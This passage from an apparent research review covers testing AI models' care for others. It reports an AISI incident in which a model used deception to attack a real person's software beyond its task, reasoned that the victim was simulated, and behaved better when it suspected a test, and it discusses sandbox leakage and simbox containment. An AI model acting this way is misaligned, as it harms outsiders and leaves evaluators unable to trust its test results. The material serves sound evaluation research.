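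A designer can test whether a strong model's care depends on who needs it by giving a person, an animal and another model the same need and measuring how much the strong model gives up for each. Changing only the dependent's described intelligence would show whether the model's concern depends on that intelligence.

### Stated care and shown care

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave several models a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, used deception to try to compromise software that belonged to a real person outside the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real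 people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

Nobody in the exercise depended on the model, so the incident shows a willingness to harm someone rather than a failure to help. It still shows what a capable model may do when a person's interests conflict with finishing its task.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the attack, with simulated responses in place of the internet. In long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the target was a real person unconnected to the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even after 16 additions, it attacked in every run they observed.

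When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition changed its conduct far more than facts about the person did. An agent with a sympathy term in its reward function would have responded to those facts. Mythos 5 behaved more like an agent under a constraint that sometimes failed.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap between statements and conduct was clear in just three models. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training against harmful conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not have the training details needed to check this.

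The models' written reasoning mentioned possible real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, so they often didn't consider the victim at all. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the person was simulated. For example, it noticed a settings file for an AI coding assistant and concluded that an AI ran the project, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the person wasn't real, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task. Anthropic found a similar tendency to disregard evidence of real surroundings in other incidents. This resembles the way people shut out a sufferer to spare themselves discomfort, though the mechanism inside the model may differ.

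In a test of care, the researcher can make two copies of a model partway through a task, ask one what it ought to do and let the other continue. The gap is then

share of cases in which the model states that it should help − share in which it helps.

A model that endorses helping in 95% of cases and helps in 60% has a gap of 35 percentage points. Both copies need the same history, because a model that has spent hours on a task may judge it differently from one that has just read a description of it. The researcher should also word the question in several ways, since AISI's results depended on the wording.

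### Models that stopped because they had to

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how often they would carry out such an attack. Mythos 5 reached the final stage in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four reached it in 1% of runs or fewer.

GPT-5.5 never reached the final stage, but it mainly cited practical difficulty when it stopped. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 also mostly cited practical barriers. Claude Opus 5 instead mainly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same score, but greater ability would probably affect them differently, because a model that stops when an attack is too hard loses its reason to stop once the attack becomes easy.

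A test of care should record these reasons too. If a coordinator leaves a subagent's computing time alone because it can't work out how to take it, a stronger version may well take it. A model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately explain why it acts, so the researcher can also remove the obstacle and see whether the coordinator then takes the time.

### When the model recognises the test

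The newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

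A model could appear to improve greatly just by recognizing tests more often. Suppose it neglects a dependent in 30% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% of the runs where it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of all runs, its overall rate of neglect is 0.98 × 30% + 0.02 × 2%, or about 29%. If a later version suspects a test in 80% of runs, the rate falls to about 8%, even though that version treats dependents no better when it doesn't suspect a test.

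Counting only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test is an imperfect solution. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, in 45% of cases it answered that its conduct was being tested. It may have suspected this earlier without writing it down, or the question may have given it the idea.

A separate problem is that agents can recognise a simulation. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise treating bad conduct in such cases as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated when they were real people. The attacks in their scenarios also went beyond what the task allowed, whether or not anyone was real.

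This advice is harder to apply to a test of care, because a model that lets a simulated dependent starve may have correctly inferred that nobody is hungry, and may have broken no rule. One solution is to give the choice a small real consequence, such as a donation to a food charity whenever the model feeds the dependent, and to tell the model about it. The model might not believe this, but the researcher can still compare its behaviour with and without the donation.

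Telling an agent that its situation is a game may also make it less aggressive. In the survival simulation of *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), pairs of agents were running out of energy and could attack each other for more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials under the default prompt but in only 17% when the prompt called the situation a game. If it had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, the label should have made it more aggressive. The percentages match five of six trials and one of six, so there may have been only six trials with each prompt, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

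Another option is to make the tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) developed a test setting that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. But tests have to keep getting more realistic as models get better at noticing small inconsistencies.

### Cannell's closed worlds

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, proposed raising artificial agents inside closed simulated worlds, or "simboxes". The agents would know nothing of computers or AI research, so they would have no reason to suspect a test. Their designers would give them improved versions of human empathy and love. Researchers would watch how the agents treated one another, keep the designs that worked and improve them over many rounds. Some agents would come to dominate their worlds, and their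 behavior afterward would be the most informative part of the test.

Testing agents in a simbox has a clear advantage over testing a language model, which can't forget what it has read. If an agent in a simbox conquered everyone and then looked after the weak, it couldn't be doing so to impress researchers, because it wouldn't know they existed. It might still believe that a god was watching, so designers would have to pay attention to the religions their agents invented.

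Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022) describes a conflict between realism and containment. A simulated world must be realistic enough to show how an agent would really behave, but more realism may make it harder to ensure that a very capable agent can't break out. Test environments can also leak information to the agents inside them. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes, a closed computing environment, had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of its research history. That agent ran on a model that already contained information about the outside world, though. Without that information, one of Cannell's agents might be unable to make sense of the same traces.

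Another objection is that AI could go wrong in too many ways to simulate them all before the results are needed. The reply is that a simbox doesn't have to reproduce every threat, because a general solution to alignment would deal with them all. A general solution would, but good behaviour in a limited set of worlds can't prove that researchers have found one.

There may also be nobody willing to pay for the computing power to run worlds rich enough to produce a human-level mind. Language models learn much of what makes them useful from text that Cannell's agents could never be trained on. The simbox would therefore test a design, which developers would have to reuse in a system trained on information about the real world. The new system's social drives might then attach to different concepts. Kim and colleagues' results suggest this could happen easily, since training aimed at one kind of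 claim also changed how the models rated the minds of animals.

An easier compromise would be to remove descriptions of AI safety tests from a language model's training text. The model would still know about computers, experiments and people who behave better when they are watched, so a capable one might work out that it was being tested.
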